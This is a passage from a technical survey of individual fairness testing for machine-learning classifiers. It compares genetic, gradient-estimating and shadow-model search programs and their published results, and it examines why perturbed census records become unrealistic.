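A genetic algorithm keeps a set of candidates, called the population, and gives each one a fitness score that measures how promising it is. Candidates with high fitness are more likely to become parents. Crossover combines values from two parents, and mutation changes some values at random. The new candidates form the next population, and the process repeats.

ExpGA, by Fan and colleagues, chooses its first population by running LIME, an explainer, on training records and ranking each record's attributes by their influence on the prediction. A record becomes a seed if its protected attribute ranks at or above a cut-off. To set the cut-off, Fan and colleagues took 100 random records, sorted them by the rank of the protected attribute and used the rank of the 20th record, so that about a fifth of records would qualify.

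This cut-off is fairly lenient. It was 7th out of 13 attributes for the Census data, 9th out of 16 for Bank Marketing and 14th out of 20 for German Credit. A German Credit record could therefore become a seed even if 13 other attributes mattered more than the protected one. A stricter cut-off would give fewer but better seeds.

For two versions of a record, x′ and x″, ExpGA's fitness is the difference between the probabilities that the model gives to the same label l:

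fit(x) = |P(l | x′) − P(l | x″)|

The chance of selecting a record is proportional to its fitness. If three records have fitness 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01, ExpGA selects them with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. In crossover, ExpGA swaps a run of neighbouring values between two records, at a rate of 0.9 on tabular data. In Fan and colleagues' example, it exchanges "lawyer" and "1" in one record for "teacher" and "3" in the other. Each unprotected value then has a 5% chance of mutating to another value of the same kind, such as "teacher" to "doctor" or 36 hours to 40. After each round, ExpGA runs the discrimination check on the whole population and saves any new discriminatory instances.

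Crossover can change several attributes at once, so the search does not have to move through the codes one unit at a time. Fan and colleagues tested how much the genetic algorithm contributes by replacing it with random exploration from the same seeds. The share of discriminatory records never exceeded 6% with random exploration, whereas it ranged from 18% to 90% on tabular data with the genetic algorithm.

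ExpGA also works on text. It uses a graph of related words to find words linked to a protected attribute, then compares versions of a text that differ in such a word, for example "actor" and "actress". Swapping words between two film reviews could break the grammar, so ExpGA builds a separate population for each review by replacing words with similar ones.

ExpGA needs the model's scores because, with decisions alone, the fitness would be 1 for a discriminatory instance and 0 for everything else, and the algorithm could not distinguish instances that are nearly discriminatory from those that are far from it. It also depends on the explainer, LIME, for its starting points. If LIME ranks the attributes wrongly, the first population contains records on which the protected attribute has little effect. The algorithm can partly recover because the fitness comes from the model's scores, not from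 LIME.

In *Dissecting Global Search*, Quan, Li and colleagues present Genetic-Random Fairness Testing (GRFT), which doesn't use an explainer. GRFT uses a genetic algorithm in the global phase and a simple random search in the local phase. They chose this division after finding that extra starting points added more discriminatory instances than extra attempts around each point.

GRFT clusters the training data, draws a seed and makes a population of random variations of it. For each variation x, it creates the other versions x₁, x₂ and so on, which differ from x only in their protected values. The fitness adds up the differences in output:

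fitness(x) = Σₖ ‖f(x) − f(xₖ)‖₁

Here f(x) is the model's output, and the double bars mean the sum of the absolute differences between the numbers in the two outputs. Suppose the protected attribute is sex, and the two versions of a record score 0.48 and 0.55. If the model returns a single score, the fitness is |0.48 − 0.55| = 0.07. If it returns a probability for each class, the outputs are (0.48, 0.52) and (0.55, 0.45), and the fitness is 0.07 + 0.07 = 0.14. This doubles the fitness of every record, so the records' ranking stays the same.

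With a threshold of 0.5, this record is a discriminatory instance. But the fitness does not include the threshold, and a larger gap does not always mean the decisions differ. The table gives the fitness for a single score.

| Scores of the two versions | Fitness | Do the decisions differ? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.48 and 0.55 | 0.07 | Yes |
| 0.70 and 0.90 | 0.20 | No |
| 0.499 and 0.501 | 0.002 | Yes |

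GRFT would rank the second record higher as a parent, even though it is the only one that is not discriminatory. This is partly reasonable, because a wider gap makes the threshold more likely to fall between the two scores. But GRFT's fitness function does not push the pair towards the threshold, and neither does ExpGA's.

If a protected attribute has more than two values, GRFT's fitness also depends on which value the record has. Suppose a record would score 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 in three age groups, with its other attributes unchanged. The fitness is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 if the record belongs to the first group but 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 if it belongs to the second.

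In each round, GRFT first checks the whole population. If any records are discriminatory, it returns them all and moves on, so a single seed can supply several starting points for the local phase, compared with at most one from ADF's global phase. If none is discriminatory, GRFT keeps the fittest record unchanged and replaces the others. It chooses two parents for each new record by drawing two random groups from the fittest 10% of the population and taking the fittest record in each.

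Quan and colleagues give an example with census records of 12 attributes, a₀ to a₁₁, of which age (a₀), race (a₆) and sex (a₇) are protected. Crossover exchanges a₁, a₂, a₄, a₆ and a₉ between the parents. Mutation then changes three unprotected attributes, a₃, a₈ and a₁₀. In the table, parent B supplies the exchanged attributes and parent A supplies the rest.

| Attribute | After crossover | After mutation |
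|---|---|---|
| a₀ (age) | from A | unchanged |
| a₁ | from B | unchanged |
| a₂ | from B | unchanged |
| a₃ | from A | 0 |
| a₄ | from B | unchanged |
| a₅ | from A | unchanged |
| a₆ (race) | from B | unchanged |
| a₇ (sex) | from A | unchanged |
| a₈ | from A | 3 |
| a₉ | from B | unchanged |
| a₁₀ | from A | 4 |
| a₁₁ | from A | unchanged |

The new record has the race of one parent and the age and sex of the other. This is harmless because the discrimination check tries every combination of protected values. GRFT clips any value outside its allowed range, as ADF does.

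GRFT's local phase is simpler than Aequitas's. It picks an unprotected attribute at random, adds or subtracts 1, and checks whether the new record is discriminatory. If it is, GRFT saves it and continues from there. If not, GRFT returns to the previous record, so the search never continues from a record that is not discriminatory. This phase needs only the model's decisions, but the global phase needs its scores. When the gap between a record's versions is almost the same across the population, the fitness gives the global phase little guidance.

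Neither genetic program uses information about which unprotected attributes are most worth changing. Du and Chen argue that test generators miss faults without this information because some unprotected attributes act together with the protected one to influence the decision. Their framework, CausalFT, supplies it to existing generators, including SG and ExpGA.

### Estimating the gradient from outputs

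A tester who has scores can also estimate the gradient and then search as a white-box program would. MAFT, by Wang and colleagues, does this by changing each attribute very slightly and measuring how the score responds. For attribute i, the estimated slope is:

gᵢ ≈ (f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x)) / h

Here f(x) is the score, h is a small number, and x + h·eᵢ is the record with h added to attribute i and nothing else changed. Wang and colleagues illustrate the formula with f(x) = x² at x = 2, where the true slope is 4. With h = 0.001, the estimate is:

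(2.001² − 2²) / 0.001 = 4.001

With two inputs, the program repeats the calculation for each. For f(x₁, x₂) = x₁² + x₂² at (2, 3), the estimates are 4.001 and 6.001, compared with true slopes of 4 and 6.

The error shrinks in proportion to h. For x² at x = 2, the formula gives (4h + h²)/h = 4 + h, so the error is exactly h. But if h is too small, rounding may erase the difference between the two scores, because computers store numbers with limited precision. ADF and EIDIG use only the signs of the slopes in the global phase, so an estimate of 4.001 works as well as the true value of 4. For a network with one output, MAFT reverses the signs when the score is 0.5 or below, so that the slopes always describe the model's confidence in its current decision.

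MAFT then follows EIDIG's two phases, using estimated gradients instead of real ones. In Wang and colleagues' tests, it performed almost as well as EIDIG.

The disadvantage is the number of queries. For a record with n attributes, one gradient requires n + 1 scores, one for the original record and one for each of n altered versions. A census record has 13 attributes, so each gradient requires 14 scores and a pair of records requires 28. A white-box tester obtains a gradient with one forward and one backward pass, however many attributes there are.

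To save time, MAFT adds h to a different attribute in each of n copies of the record and sends the copies to the model as one batch. Each gradient then needs only two calls, one for the batch and one for the original record. This is much faster on the tester's own computer, but the model still scores 14 records for each gradient.

The difference matters when a service limits the number of records it will score or charges for each one. The 134,000 gradients in EIDIG's local phase would take about 1.9 million scores at 14 scores per gradient, not counting the discrimination checks. A service that scored ten records a second would need about 52 hours.

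The method also depends on what the model accepts and returns:

- **Decisions only.** A tiny change almost never flips a decision, so nearly every estimated slope is zero.
- **Rounded scores.** If the true slope is 0.02, a step of 0.001 changes the score by 0.00002. A service that reports three decimal places will usually return the same score twice.
- **Whole-number inputs.** A live system may reject an occupation code of 1.001. The tester then has to set h to 1, which measures the effect of moving to the next code and says little about moving to the previous one.
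- **Models that jump.** A tiny step usually leaves a random forest's score unchanged, so the estimated slope is zero.

The last case limits how far the term "model-agnostic" in MAFT's title applies in practice. MAFT can query a random forest, but its small steps give it almost no guidance there. Wang and colleagues designed it for neural networks, whose scores change smoothly.

### Taking the gradient from a substitute network

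A tester can also train a second network to imitate the tested model, instead of estimating each slope from fresh queries. The tester has full access to the imitation and can compute its gradients directly. Jiang and Shen (2023) take this approach in BREAM, which uses imitations called shadow models to search a black-box network. Discriminatory instances are denser in some parts of the input space than in others, so BREAM divides the space into regions and assigns search effort accordingly. It also updates the shadow models during the search.

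A shadow model needs to resemble the tested network only well enough to suggest good search directions. If its slopes have the wrong signs in some region, the search there becomes inefficient, but the check on the real network still filters out failed candidates. The shadow model is likely to be least reliable where the tester has made few queries.

*FairLint-DL* also describes a tool that searches with the gradients of a substitute network, but it trains the substitute without using the tested model's answers. The developer selects a data file and names the column that holds the outcomes, such as income above $50,000. The tool then trains a network with about 4,000 weights to predict that column. In its global phase, it follows the gradient to increase a measure of discrimination. In its local phase, it adds random noise to the unprotected attributes and keeps the records for which the measure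 stays above 0.1 bits.

The search runs entirely on this substitute, so it tests what one small network learns from the data. This suits the tool's stated purpose of warning developers about a dataset before they build a model, but it does not test a deployed model. The bank's model might have a different structure, use different attributes or include corrections for fairness, and the paper warns that the bias in the substitute may differ from that in a production model. The discrimination check cannot catch such differences because the tool does not run it on the deployed model.

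The measure is a further problem. DICE, which also reports discrimination in bits, gives zero when all versions of a record receive similar scores. The formula in *FairLint-DL* first averages the predicted probabilities over all the versions and then computes the entropy of that average:

Q = −P log₂ P − (1 − P) log₂(1 − P)

Here P is the average probability of the positive outcome. If every version of a record scores exactly 0.7, the protected attributes have no effect, yet Q is 0.88 bits, far above the cut-off of 0.1. Q exceeds the cut-off whenever P is between about 0.013 and 0.987, whether or not the versions differ. As published, the formula mainly measures the uncertainty of the network's predictions. A search that increases Q pushes the average score towards 0.5, which can bring records closer to the decision boundary but does not increase the effect of the protected attributes.

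The tool classed 96% of 500 test records from Adult and all 200 from German Credit as discriminatory. The German Credit network was right on 68.5% of its test records, slightly worse than always predicting good credit, which would be right about 70% of the time because 700 of the dataset's 1,000 applicants are good risks. A network this unsure gives high values of Q for almost everyone.

To test a deployed model, a developer could replace the outcome column with that model's decisions before training the substitute. The substitute would then imitate the deployed model, and the search could produce records to try. The developer would still have to run the discrimination check on the deployed model to find out which of those records are discriminatory instances.

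## Choosing between gradient-based and black-box search

Whether white-box or black-box search performs better depends heavily on how each team set up its comparison. Researchers often treat white-box search as the stronger method and black-box search as a fallback for testers who cannot see inside the model, and Wang and colleagues wrote in 2024 that existing black-box methods were "far behind". That is true of the two oldest guided black-box programs in some tests, but newer ones have beaten gradient search in others.

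### The early results for gradients

Zhang and colleagues compared ADF with Aequitas on neural networks. Each program made the usual 1,000 global attempts (600 for German Credit) and 1,000 local attempts around each instance found. In the table, "starting points" are the instances found in the global phase, and the totals exclude duplicates.

| Dataset and protected attribute | Starting points: Aequitas | Starting points: ADF | Total instances: Aequitas | Total instances: ADF |
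|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, age | 101 | 658 | 6,045 | 256,980 |
| Census, race | 95 | 456 | 4,737 | 139,179 |
| Census, sex | 37 | 334 | 2,930 | 47,644 |
| Bank, age | 43 | 872 | 8,949 | 364,758 |
| German Credit, age | 175 | 594 | 38,479 | 233,664 |
| German Credit, sex | 47 | 451 | 4,996 | 73,497 |

On average, ADF found 25 times as many instances as Aequitas, mostly because it had more starting points. Each starting point allowed 1,000 more attempts, so for sex on the Census data ADF had about 334,000 local attempts and Aequitas 37,000. When Zhang and colleagues gave both programs the same starting points, ADF found 2.5 times as many instances. They attribute ADF's lead to the gradient, which did help in both phases, and add that Aequitas often generates the same record twice. But across the six settings, ADF had 8.9 times as many starting points and generated 9.6 times as many distinct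 records, so duplicates explain little of the lead.

For SG, which builds local decision trees, Zhang and colleagues instead set a limit of 500 seconds. ADF found 6.5 times as many discriminatory instances, mainly because it generated records much faster. The share of records that were discriminatory was almost the same (42.8% for ADF and 41.5% for SG). SG's original code was not public, so Zhang and colleagues wrote their own version, which may account for some of the difference in speed.

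MAFT estimates gradients from the model's scores, so it doesn't need access to the weights. In Wang and colleagues' tests on seven datasets, it found 5.6% more instances than EIDIG at a 16% lower speed, and neither difference was statistically significant. A tester who can see only the scores can therefore get about as much guidance as one who can see the weights. The step size used for the estimate made little difference between 0.00001 and 10. Wang and colleagues recommend a step of 1, which moves a coded attribute to its next value, so the tester doesn't need to send the model fractional codes.

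MAFT generated nearly 15 times as many instances as Aequitas but was 28% slower per instance. The evaluation did not include ExpGA, a genetic program that had appeared two years earlier.

### One hour for each program

Xiao and colleagues did include ExpGA. They gave each program one hour on each neural network and averaged five runs. The programs that change raw values found these numbers of instances:

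| Dataset and protected attribute | Aequitas | SG | ADF | EIDIG | NeuronFair | ExpGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 3,484 | 1,806 | 11,540 | 12,503 | 12,791 | 40,877 |
| Adult, race | 3,393 | 2,893 | 11,827 | 11,330 | 11,991 | 4,215 |
| Adult, age | 3,982 | 14,858 | 12,078 | 12,382 | 13,214 | 45,615 |
| German Credit, sex | 1,671 | 9,241 | 4,842 | 5,201 | 4,469 | 158,687 |
| German Credit, age | 1,645 | 12,854 | 6,090 | 6,494 | 6,532 | 43,202 |
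| Bank, age | 1,435 | 9,276 | 3,979 | 4,731 | 5,143 | 24,691 |
| MEPS, sex | 1,549 | 5,922 | 5,555 | 4,914 | 3,970 | 32,580 |

ExpGA found more than any of the three gradient programs in six of the seven settings. SG also beat all three in five settings, although it had done much worse than ADF in the earlier test. For age on the census data, ADF ran at about half the speed Zhang and colleagues had measured, while SG ran almost four times as fast as it had in their test. Differences in code and hardware can evidently change which of two programs does better.

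The exception for ExpGA is race on Adult. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to ExpGA's reliance on LIME. If LIME seldom ranks race high enough, ExpGA soon runs out of seeds. Lack of time was not the reason, because at its reported speed of 9.73 instances per second, ExpGA must have stopped after about seven minutes.

The one-hour limit also favours programs that start quickly. In later tests by Quan and colleagues, EIDIG took about three hours to complete the full schedule and ADF took about eleven. With sex as the protected attribute in the Adult dataset, ADF found 11,540 instances in the one-hour test by Xiao and colleagues, but 47,644 when Zhang and colleagues let it finish. The higher count exceeds ExpGA's 40,877, although it comes from a different network.

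Xiao and colleagues ran only the black-box programs on random forests. SG found more instances than ExpGA in five of the seven settings, for example 7,338 compared with 1,799 for sex on German Credit. ExpGA found more for sex and age on Adult but only 286 for race, compared with SG's 1,316. Aequitas never found more than 846.

### Genetic search without a time limit

Quan and colleagues ran every program, including their own GRFT, through its full schedule. The table shows their results for single protected attributes on unrepaired networks. LSAC is a dataset on law school students.

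| Dataset and protected attribute | ADF | EIDIG | NeuronFair | ExpGA | GRFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, age | 229,544 | 244,015 | 288,467 | 26,117 | 496,374 |
| Census, sex | 50,331 | 57,130 | 22,366 | 2,831 | 222,461 |
| Census, race | 45,150 | 53,986 | 37,366 | 33 | 400,136 |
| Bank, age | 236,844 | 257,761 | 198,884 | 9,023 | 138,389 |
| German Credit, age | 197,949 | 229,846 | 217,692 | 19,232 | 497,263 |
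| German Credit, sex | 30,052 | 31,285 | 136,119 | 0 | 269,214 |
| COMPAS, sex | 170 | 244 | 118 | 272 | 382 |
| COMPAS, race | 150 | 158 | 81 | 84 | 261 |
| LSAC, sex | 77,172 | 30,371 | 20,825 | 14,389 | 265,654 |
| LSAC, race | 168,425 | 135,550 | 123,468 | 14,070 | 614,612 |

Quan and colleagues write that GRFT found the most instances in every setting, but their figures show two exceptions among the 16 settings, which include tests that combined attributes. GRFT found fewer instances than all three gradient programs on Bank, and again on Census when age and race varied together.

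ExpGA did far worse here than in the one-hour comparison. With sex as the protected attribute on German Credit, it found 158,687 instances for Xiao and colleagues and none for Quan and colleagues. Xiao and colleagues' network classified its 600 records perfectly, while Quan and colleagues' network was right 76% of the time. A single pair of networks can't show whether this difference in accuracy caused the gap in instances found, but the gap is large enough to make any general ranking of ExpGA unreliable.

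Quan and colleagues also tested networks after six kinds of repair. The table shows the average number of instances per dataset, or per setting for the unrepaired networks.

| Repair | ADF | EIDIG | NeuronFair | ExpGA | GRFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 140,958 | 145,420 | 138,038 | 13,827 | 358,843 |
| Retraining on discriminatory instances | 46,161 | 35,179 | 23,984 | 6,565 | 147,134 |
| Multitask learning | 315,654 | 345,710 | 172,434 | 14,763 | 575,645 |
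| Flipping protected values in the training data | 979 | 840 | 2,011 | 620 | 7,217 |
| Faire | 90,542 | 90,517 | 82,228 | 3,753 | 278,344 |
| CARE | 82,873 | 82,259 | 85,937 | 7,551 | 196,784 |
| RULER | 53,530 | 61,026 | 68,528 | 5,689 | 196,444 |

Faire repairs networks by penalizing neurons linked to the protected attribute. On these repaired networks, GRFT found on average 3.07 times as many instances as EIDIG in 0.96% of the time (84 seconds compared with 8,728). But GRFT didn't always come first. It did so in 21 of the 28 combinations of repair and dataset in which any program found instances, and on Bank it lost to a gradient-based program after four of the six repairs.

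GRFT leads because it makes more attempts. On the unrepaired Census networks, its global phase produced an average of 5,072 starting points, compared with 526 for EIDIG. At 1,000 local attempts per starting point, GRFT would have made about 5.1 million attempts and EIDIG 526,000. About 9% of GRFT's attempts would then have added an instance, compared with 37% of EIDIG's. These figures are rough, and the published counts contain at least one error, since ADF's total for Bank is slightly higher than its 236 starting points could have produced.

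GRFT can make so many attempts because it sends its seeds through the network in batches, while the rival programs ran without batching. Deep learning software can compute gradients for many records at once, so a better implementation of ADF or EIDIG would probably close part of the speed gap, although Quan and colleagues say that gradient search is hard to batch.

Another of their experiments swapped the phases of different programs, using 1,000 Census seeds and only 100 local attempts per starting point.

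| Global phase | Local phase | Instances | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRFT | GRFT (random) | 13,079 | 1.79 |
| GRFT | EIDIG | 23,039 | 706 |
| GRFT | NeuronFair | 19,738 | 2,497 |
| EIDIG | GRFT (random) | 2,340 | 22 |
| NeuronFair | GRFT (random) | 1,944 | 29 |

When both were paired with GRFT's global phase, EIDIG's gradients found 76% more instances than random changes but took almost 400 times as long. Gradients found more instances per attempt but fewer per second. A hybrid of black-box global search and white-box local search found the most instances.

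### Starting points and the split of the budget

Programs also differ in how they divide attempts between the phases. Quan and colleagues gave each of three gradient programs 100,000 local attempts, split across varying numbers of starting points.

| Starting points × attempts around each | ADF | EIDIG | NeuronFair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1,000 | 17,694 | 15,438 | 13,232 |
| 200 × 500 | 21,623 | 19,332 | 16,223 |
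| 400 × 250 | 25,341 | 23,058 | 19,296 |
| 500 × 200 | 27,525 | 24,834 | 20,984 |

Spreading the attempts over five times as many starting points raised each program's count by 56% to 61%, a larger gain than switching from EIDIG to ADF gave at any of these splits. ADF, the oldest of the three, had the highest count every time, because a fixed number of attempts removes the benefit of EIDIG's speed.

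The budget leaves out the computation needed to find starting points. This is substantial when starting points are rare, although Quan and colleagues consider it minor because the global phase takes far fewer steps than the local phase. At Aequitas's rate of 37 successes in 1,000 for sex on Census, finding 500 starting points would take about 13,500 global attempts.

Better seeds reduce the amount of search needed. Ma and colleagues counted how many of 1,000 seeds were already discriminatory before any search. On average, 4.1% of random seeds were, compared with 11.2% of seeds drawn from clusters and 41.5% of seeds chosen with I&D, their method of comparing the tested model with a second one. Clustering did not help on the Bank dataset, where 2.8% of clustered seeds were discriminatory, compared with 2.9% of random seeds.

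They then ran four programs with their usual seeds and with I&D's, allowing 100 seeds and 100 local attempts around each starting point.

| Program | Average instances with usual seeds | Average instances with I&D seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Aequitas | 123 | 3,225 |
| SG | 371 | 415 |
| ADF | 3,621 | 4,228 |
| EIDIG | 3,097 | 4,285 |

With its usual random seeds, Aequitas found about one instance for every 29 that ADF found. When both used I&D seeds, ADF's lead was only 31%, and Aequitas slightly outperformed EIDIG running on EIDIG's usual seeds. Much of the apparent advantage of gradients in the early comparisons therefore came from where the search began. SG gained little from the I&D seeds, which fits its low speed, since extra seeds are of limited use to a program that has trouble using those it already has.

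I&D has drawbacks too, because the tester needs the training data, has to train a second model and has to run the tested model on every record in the dataset. Running it on the 32,561 Census records would take about 54 minutes on a service that answers ten queries a second.

### The model under test

A program's rank can also change with the fairness of the model. NeuronFair found slightly fewer instances than ADF and EIDIG on unrepaired networks, but more than twice as many as either on networks trained with flipped protected values, where all three counts fell by more than 98%. Quan and colleagues suggest that fairer models may have smoother gradients, which give a search less guidance. A comparison on unrepaired models may therefore be a poor guide to choosing a program for checking a repaired one.

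Du and Chen (2024), in *Contexts Matter*, examined how training affects the results across 10,800 cases. They started from a baseline with well-tuned training settings and data from which they had removed two kinds of bias. They then changed one condition at a time:

- training settings, such as the learning rate and the number of layers
- selection bias, where some groups are over-represented among the records with a given outcome
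- label bias, where the recorded outcomes themselves favour some groups

Researchers ran Aequitas, ADF and EIDIG on 12 datasets (36 combinations) and measured the share of generated records that were discriminatory. With untuned settings, the programs did better than the baseline in only 15 combinations. They did better in 22 when the training data had selection bias, and in 23 when it had label bias. A high success rate may therefore reflect biased training data more than a good search program.

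The ranking of the programs also changed. On German Credit, EIDIG was the best of the three under the baseline and the worst under label bias. Du and Chen had modified all three programs to increase general measures of test coverage, such as the number of neurons the tests activate, so these rankings may not hold for the original versions. It is more certain that, for every dataset and program, the ten variants of each condition gave significantly different success rates.

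### What a raw count leaves out

The number of discriminatory instances a search finds does not show how many the model has. In one run on the Census data, GRFT found 72,729 instances that ADF, EIDIG and NeuronFair had all missed, and only 259 that any of them had also found. With so little overlap, each program must be sampling a small part of a much larger set. If a search finds 50,000 instances on one model and 100,000 on another, the difference may come from how long the search ran rather than how the models behave.

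A low count also does not show that a model is good. After the networks underwent multitask learning, none of the programs found any instances on German Credit or COMPAS. Quan and colleagues explain that these networks had become so inaccurate that they gave every record the same output. Such a model cannot treat two versions of a person differently, but it is useless for making decisions.

Readers can interpret a count of instances only if the tester also reports the number of distinct records tried, queries used and starting points, along with the model's accuracy. Even then, they could not tell from the count how many separate causes the instances have. Quan and colleagues note that grouping instances into clusters measures their variety but does not directly reveal why the network is unfair.

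### A procedure for choosing

Whether a tester needs a search program depends on the purpose of the test. To prove that a fault exists, a tester can run the discrimination check on real records. At Ma and colleagues' average rate of 4.1%, 100 randomly chosen records would include at least one discriminatory instance about 98% of the time, though a fairer model would require more records. To estimate how often a fault occurs, the tester should sample from the population of interest. Search is worthwhile when the check finds no discrimination in real records, or when developers need many discriminatory instances to repair the model.

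The choice also depends on the type of model. For tree ensembles, AFT is the best-supported choice, or BoxQTE if the tester has access to the trees. For other models without usable gradients, trying both SG and ExpGA makes sense because neither was reliably better on random forests. For text, GRFT is the better-supported black-box choice. On a classifier of film reviews, it found 298 instances in 26 minutes, while ExpGA found 8 in 29 minutes.

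For neural networks that take tabular records, the choice depends on access and on the cost of queries.

| What the tester can use | Reasonable first choice |
|---|---|
| Weights, with little time | GRFT |
| Weights, with hours to spare | GRFT's global phase, then EIDIG's local phase |
| Scores, with cheap queries | GRFT |
| Scores, with limited queries | A short trial of GRFT and MAFT |
| Decisions only, with the training data | Aequitas with I&D seeds |
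| Decisions only, without the training data | Aequitas, or random sampling if instances are common |

GRFT's speed matters much less when queries are limited. If a check takes two queries and 9% of attempts succeed, GRFT needs roughly 21 queries per instance in its local phase. On top of these checks, MAFT uses up to 28 queries to estimate gradients every five attempts for a 13-attribute record. If it matches EIDIG's success rate of 37%, it also needs about 21 queries per instance. MAFT needs more queries as the number of attributes grows, while GRFT's checks take the same number.

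With any of these programs, the tester should spread the local attempts over many starting points. If any budget remains, running a second program is likely to add more than running the first for longer, because the programs' results overlap so little.

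## How changing raw attribute values produces unrealistic records

A search program counts a discriminatory instance whether or not the record could describe a real person. In their survey, Chen, Zhang and colleagues note that researchers treat a generated record as effective if it produces the intended change in output, and that no technique guarantees a natural record. Most of the programs described so far change attribute values directly and separately, which is called raw-value perturbation. In a real population, the values depend on one another, so separate changes can produce combinations that few or no people have.

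### Why separate changes break a record

In Adult's training set, about 40% of the records describe husbands and about 33% describe women, but almost none describe a female husband. Suppose a program makes new records by drawing each attribute separately, with the same frequencies as in the data. The share of female husbands is then:

0.40 × 0.33 ≈ 0.13

That is about 4,300 female husbands in a set of 32,561 records. The new set still has the same shares of husbands (40%) and women (33%) as the real data, so a tester who compares one attribute at a time will find nothing wrong.

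More dependencies between attributes make the problem worse. If a random record has a 90% chance of satisfying each of ten dependencies independently, only about 35% of random records satisfy all ten.

Adult has about 100,000 possible records for every real one. This ratio alone does not show that most possible records are unrealistic, because many describe plausible people whom the census did not happen to sample. A missing or rare combination of values is suspicious when each value is common, because chance would then have produced the combination many times. For example, the training set has about 13,000 husbands, so chance cannot explain why almost none of them are women.

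Du and Chen inferred a causal graph from the Adult dataset and found a direct link from age to marital status. Adult therefore does not fit well with Zhang and colleagues' description of the attributes in most tables as "relatively independent". Such independence would allow Themis and Aequitas to generate each value separately. Zhang and colleagues see dependence mainly as a problem for text, where a random word rarely fits its sentence.

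### What ADF's changes mean

ADF, the gradient-based program by Zhang and colleagues, turned a real census record into a discriminatory instance in a single step. The column names that Zhao and colleagues list with their code match the positions in this record. The dataset's documentation lists each attribute's categories, and ADF's codes appear to number them in that order, starting from 0. The codes for sex fit this numbering, since the documentation lists female before male. The numbering also gives a plausible original record, a married man listed as a husband.

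| Attribute | Seed | After ADF's step |
|---|---|---|
| Type of employer | 0 (private) | 1 (self-employed, not incorporated) |
| Marital status | 0 (married) | 0 (married) |
| Occupation | 1 (craft and repair) | 2 (other service) |
| Family relationship | 2 (husband) | 1 (own child) |
| Weekly hours | 40 | 41 |
| Native country | 100 (missing) | 39 (last in ADF's range) |

The extra hour is the only small change. The man has moved from a private employer to self-employment and from a craft to a service job. He is still married, but the record now lists him as a child of the household instead of a husband. Some married men live with their parents, so the record is possible, but much less typical than the seed. "Husband" and "own child" are one unit apart only because they are next to each other in the list, where the next value down is "wife".

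The change in relationship has one accidental benefit. Switching the seed's sex would give a female husband, whereas "own child" suits either sex.

The new country comes from clipping rather than from the gradient. ADF clips every attribute, including those the search has not changed, so any seed with a missing country would be assigned country 39 at the first step, even if the gradient had given no direction for that attribute.

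The third of the 13 numbers is a sampling weight, which estimates how many people the record represents and does not describe the person. In this example, ADF's local phase has a 5.7% chance of changing it next. Changing the weight cannot make the person less realistic, but the changed record can be counted as another discriminatory instance even though it describes the same person.

### What clipping protects

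Zhang and colleagues use clipping to filter out "unreal" inputs, which keeps each value within its allowed range. Xiao and colleagues illustrate unrealistic test cases with a loan to a 10-year-old, as do Chen, Zhang and colleagues. A lower limit on age would prevent that case.

Clipping limits each attribute separately, so it cannot rule out unrealistic combinations of values. Any ranges that allow both male husbands and female wives also allow female husbands and male wives.

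Evidence from a related field suggests that records often combine individually valid values in invalid ways. A counterfactual explanation is an altered record that shows what would have to change for a model to reach a different decision. *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations via Denial Constraints* (2026) compares programs that generate such records by checking their output against denial constraints, which are rules that forbid particular combinations of values. For every existing method in the comparison, including those that model the distribution of the data, every record broke at least one rule even when each value was valid on its own. The average was between 3.5 and 4.1 broken rules per record.

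These figures may overstate the problem, because a program inferred the rules from the data and some may describe coincidences in the sample rather than real limits on people. The experiment did not include fairness testers, but the same difficulty arose for the programs it did include: changing some attributes while keeping the whole record coherent.

### Where the unrealism enters

Some searches produce unrealistic records from the start. Themis draws every value uniformly from its range, which ignores the dependencies between attributes and how often each value occurs in real data. With six family relationships and two sexes, one random record in six is a female husband or a male wife. Aequitas also starts with random records, and its local phase then searches around the discriminatory ones, which may themselves be unrealistic. SG, which searches with local decision trees, often starts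 from real records, but its constraint solver can give any value to an attribute that its conditions do not restrict.

Crossover creates a different problem because it combines the records of people who may have little in common. ExpGA swaps a run of neighbouring values between two records. In the Adult dataset, the columns for marital status, occupation and family relationship are adjacent, so a swap will often move all three together. Sex comes two columns after relationship, so if the run ends between them, a man's record can receive a wife's marital status and relationship.

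GRFT begins each search with variations of a single seed, so its parents are more alike. But it swaps individual attributes between them instead of runs of attributes, and then mutates some of them. The worked example by Quan and colleagues has 12 attributes, with age, race and sex in the same positions as in the Adult dataset once the sampling weight is removed. If the other columns match too, the mutation sets marital status to 0 and leaves family relationship unchanged. "Unmarried" is one of the relationship categories, so such a change can produce a record that lists the same person as both married and unmarried.

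Small steps can also accumulate, because each change in the published pseudocode for ADF's local phase starts from the result of the last one. An attribute that moves up or down by 1 at random is typically about √n units from its starting point after n steps. The table applies this to 1,000 local attempts, assuming the probabilities from the census example stay fixed and ignoring the limits of each attribute's range.

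| Attribute | Probability of being chosen | Expected steps | Typical distance from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly hours | 61.2% | 612 | 25 |
| Native country | 13.1% | 131 | 11 |
| Family relationship | 2.0% | 20 | 4.5 |

A drift of 25 hours turns a full-time work week into a part-time or very long one. The drift in family relationship could cross almost the whole list of codes, which runs only from 0 to 5. ADF recalculates the probabilities as it searches, so the real distances will differ, but the local phase may not stay close to the person it started from.

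Finally, following the gradient can produce unrealistic records, because the gradient shows which changes affect the model's output but not which are plausible. The training data contained only real combinations, so the network was not directly trained to score a female husband or a married child. Its output for such records is an extrapolation and may be erratic. A search for disagreement between two outputs may therefore favor these records.

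### Whether the gradient is to blame

The programs' designs suggest that how realistic the records are depends more on where the search starts and how far it moves than on whether it uses gradients. ADF starts from real people's records, and its global phase takes at most ten steps, each moving an attribute by one unit unless clipping intervenes. Aequitas uses no gradients, but its random starting records may be unrealistic before the search changes anything. MAFT is also a black-box program, but it starts and moves much as EIDIG does, so its records should be about as realistic as EIDIG's.

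Following the gradient could still affect how realistic the records are. A gradient step often changes many attributes at once, and in the census example a single step changed five. To isolate the gradient's effect, a tester would run two searches from the same real records, one following the gradient and the other choosing directions at random, and let both change the same number of attributes by the same amounts. Comparing ADF with Aequitas does not isolate it, because the two programs also differ in their starting points and step patterns.

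Distance is also hard to interpret when the attributes are categories. ADF's step changed the occupation code by only one, but this put the man in a different line of work. The number of changed attributes is often a better guide than the sum of the changes in their codes.

### How many discriminatory instances are invalid

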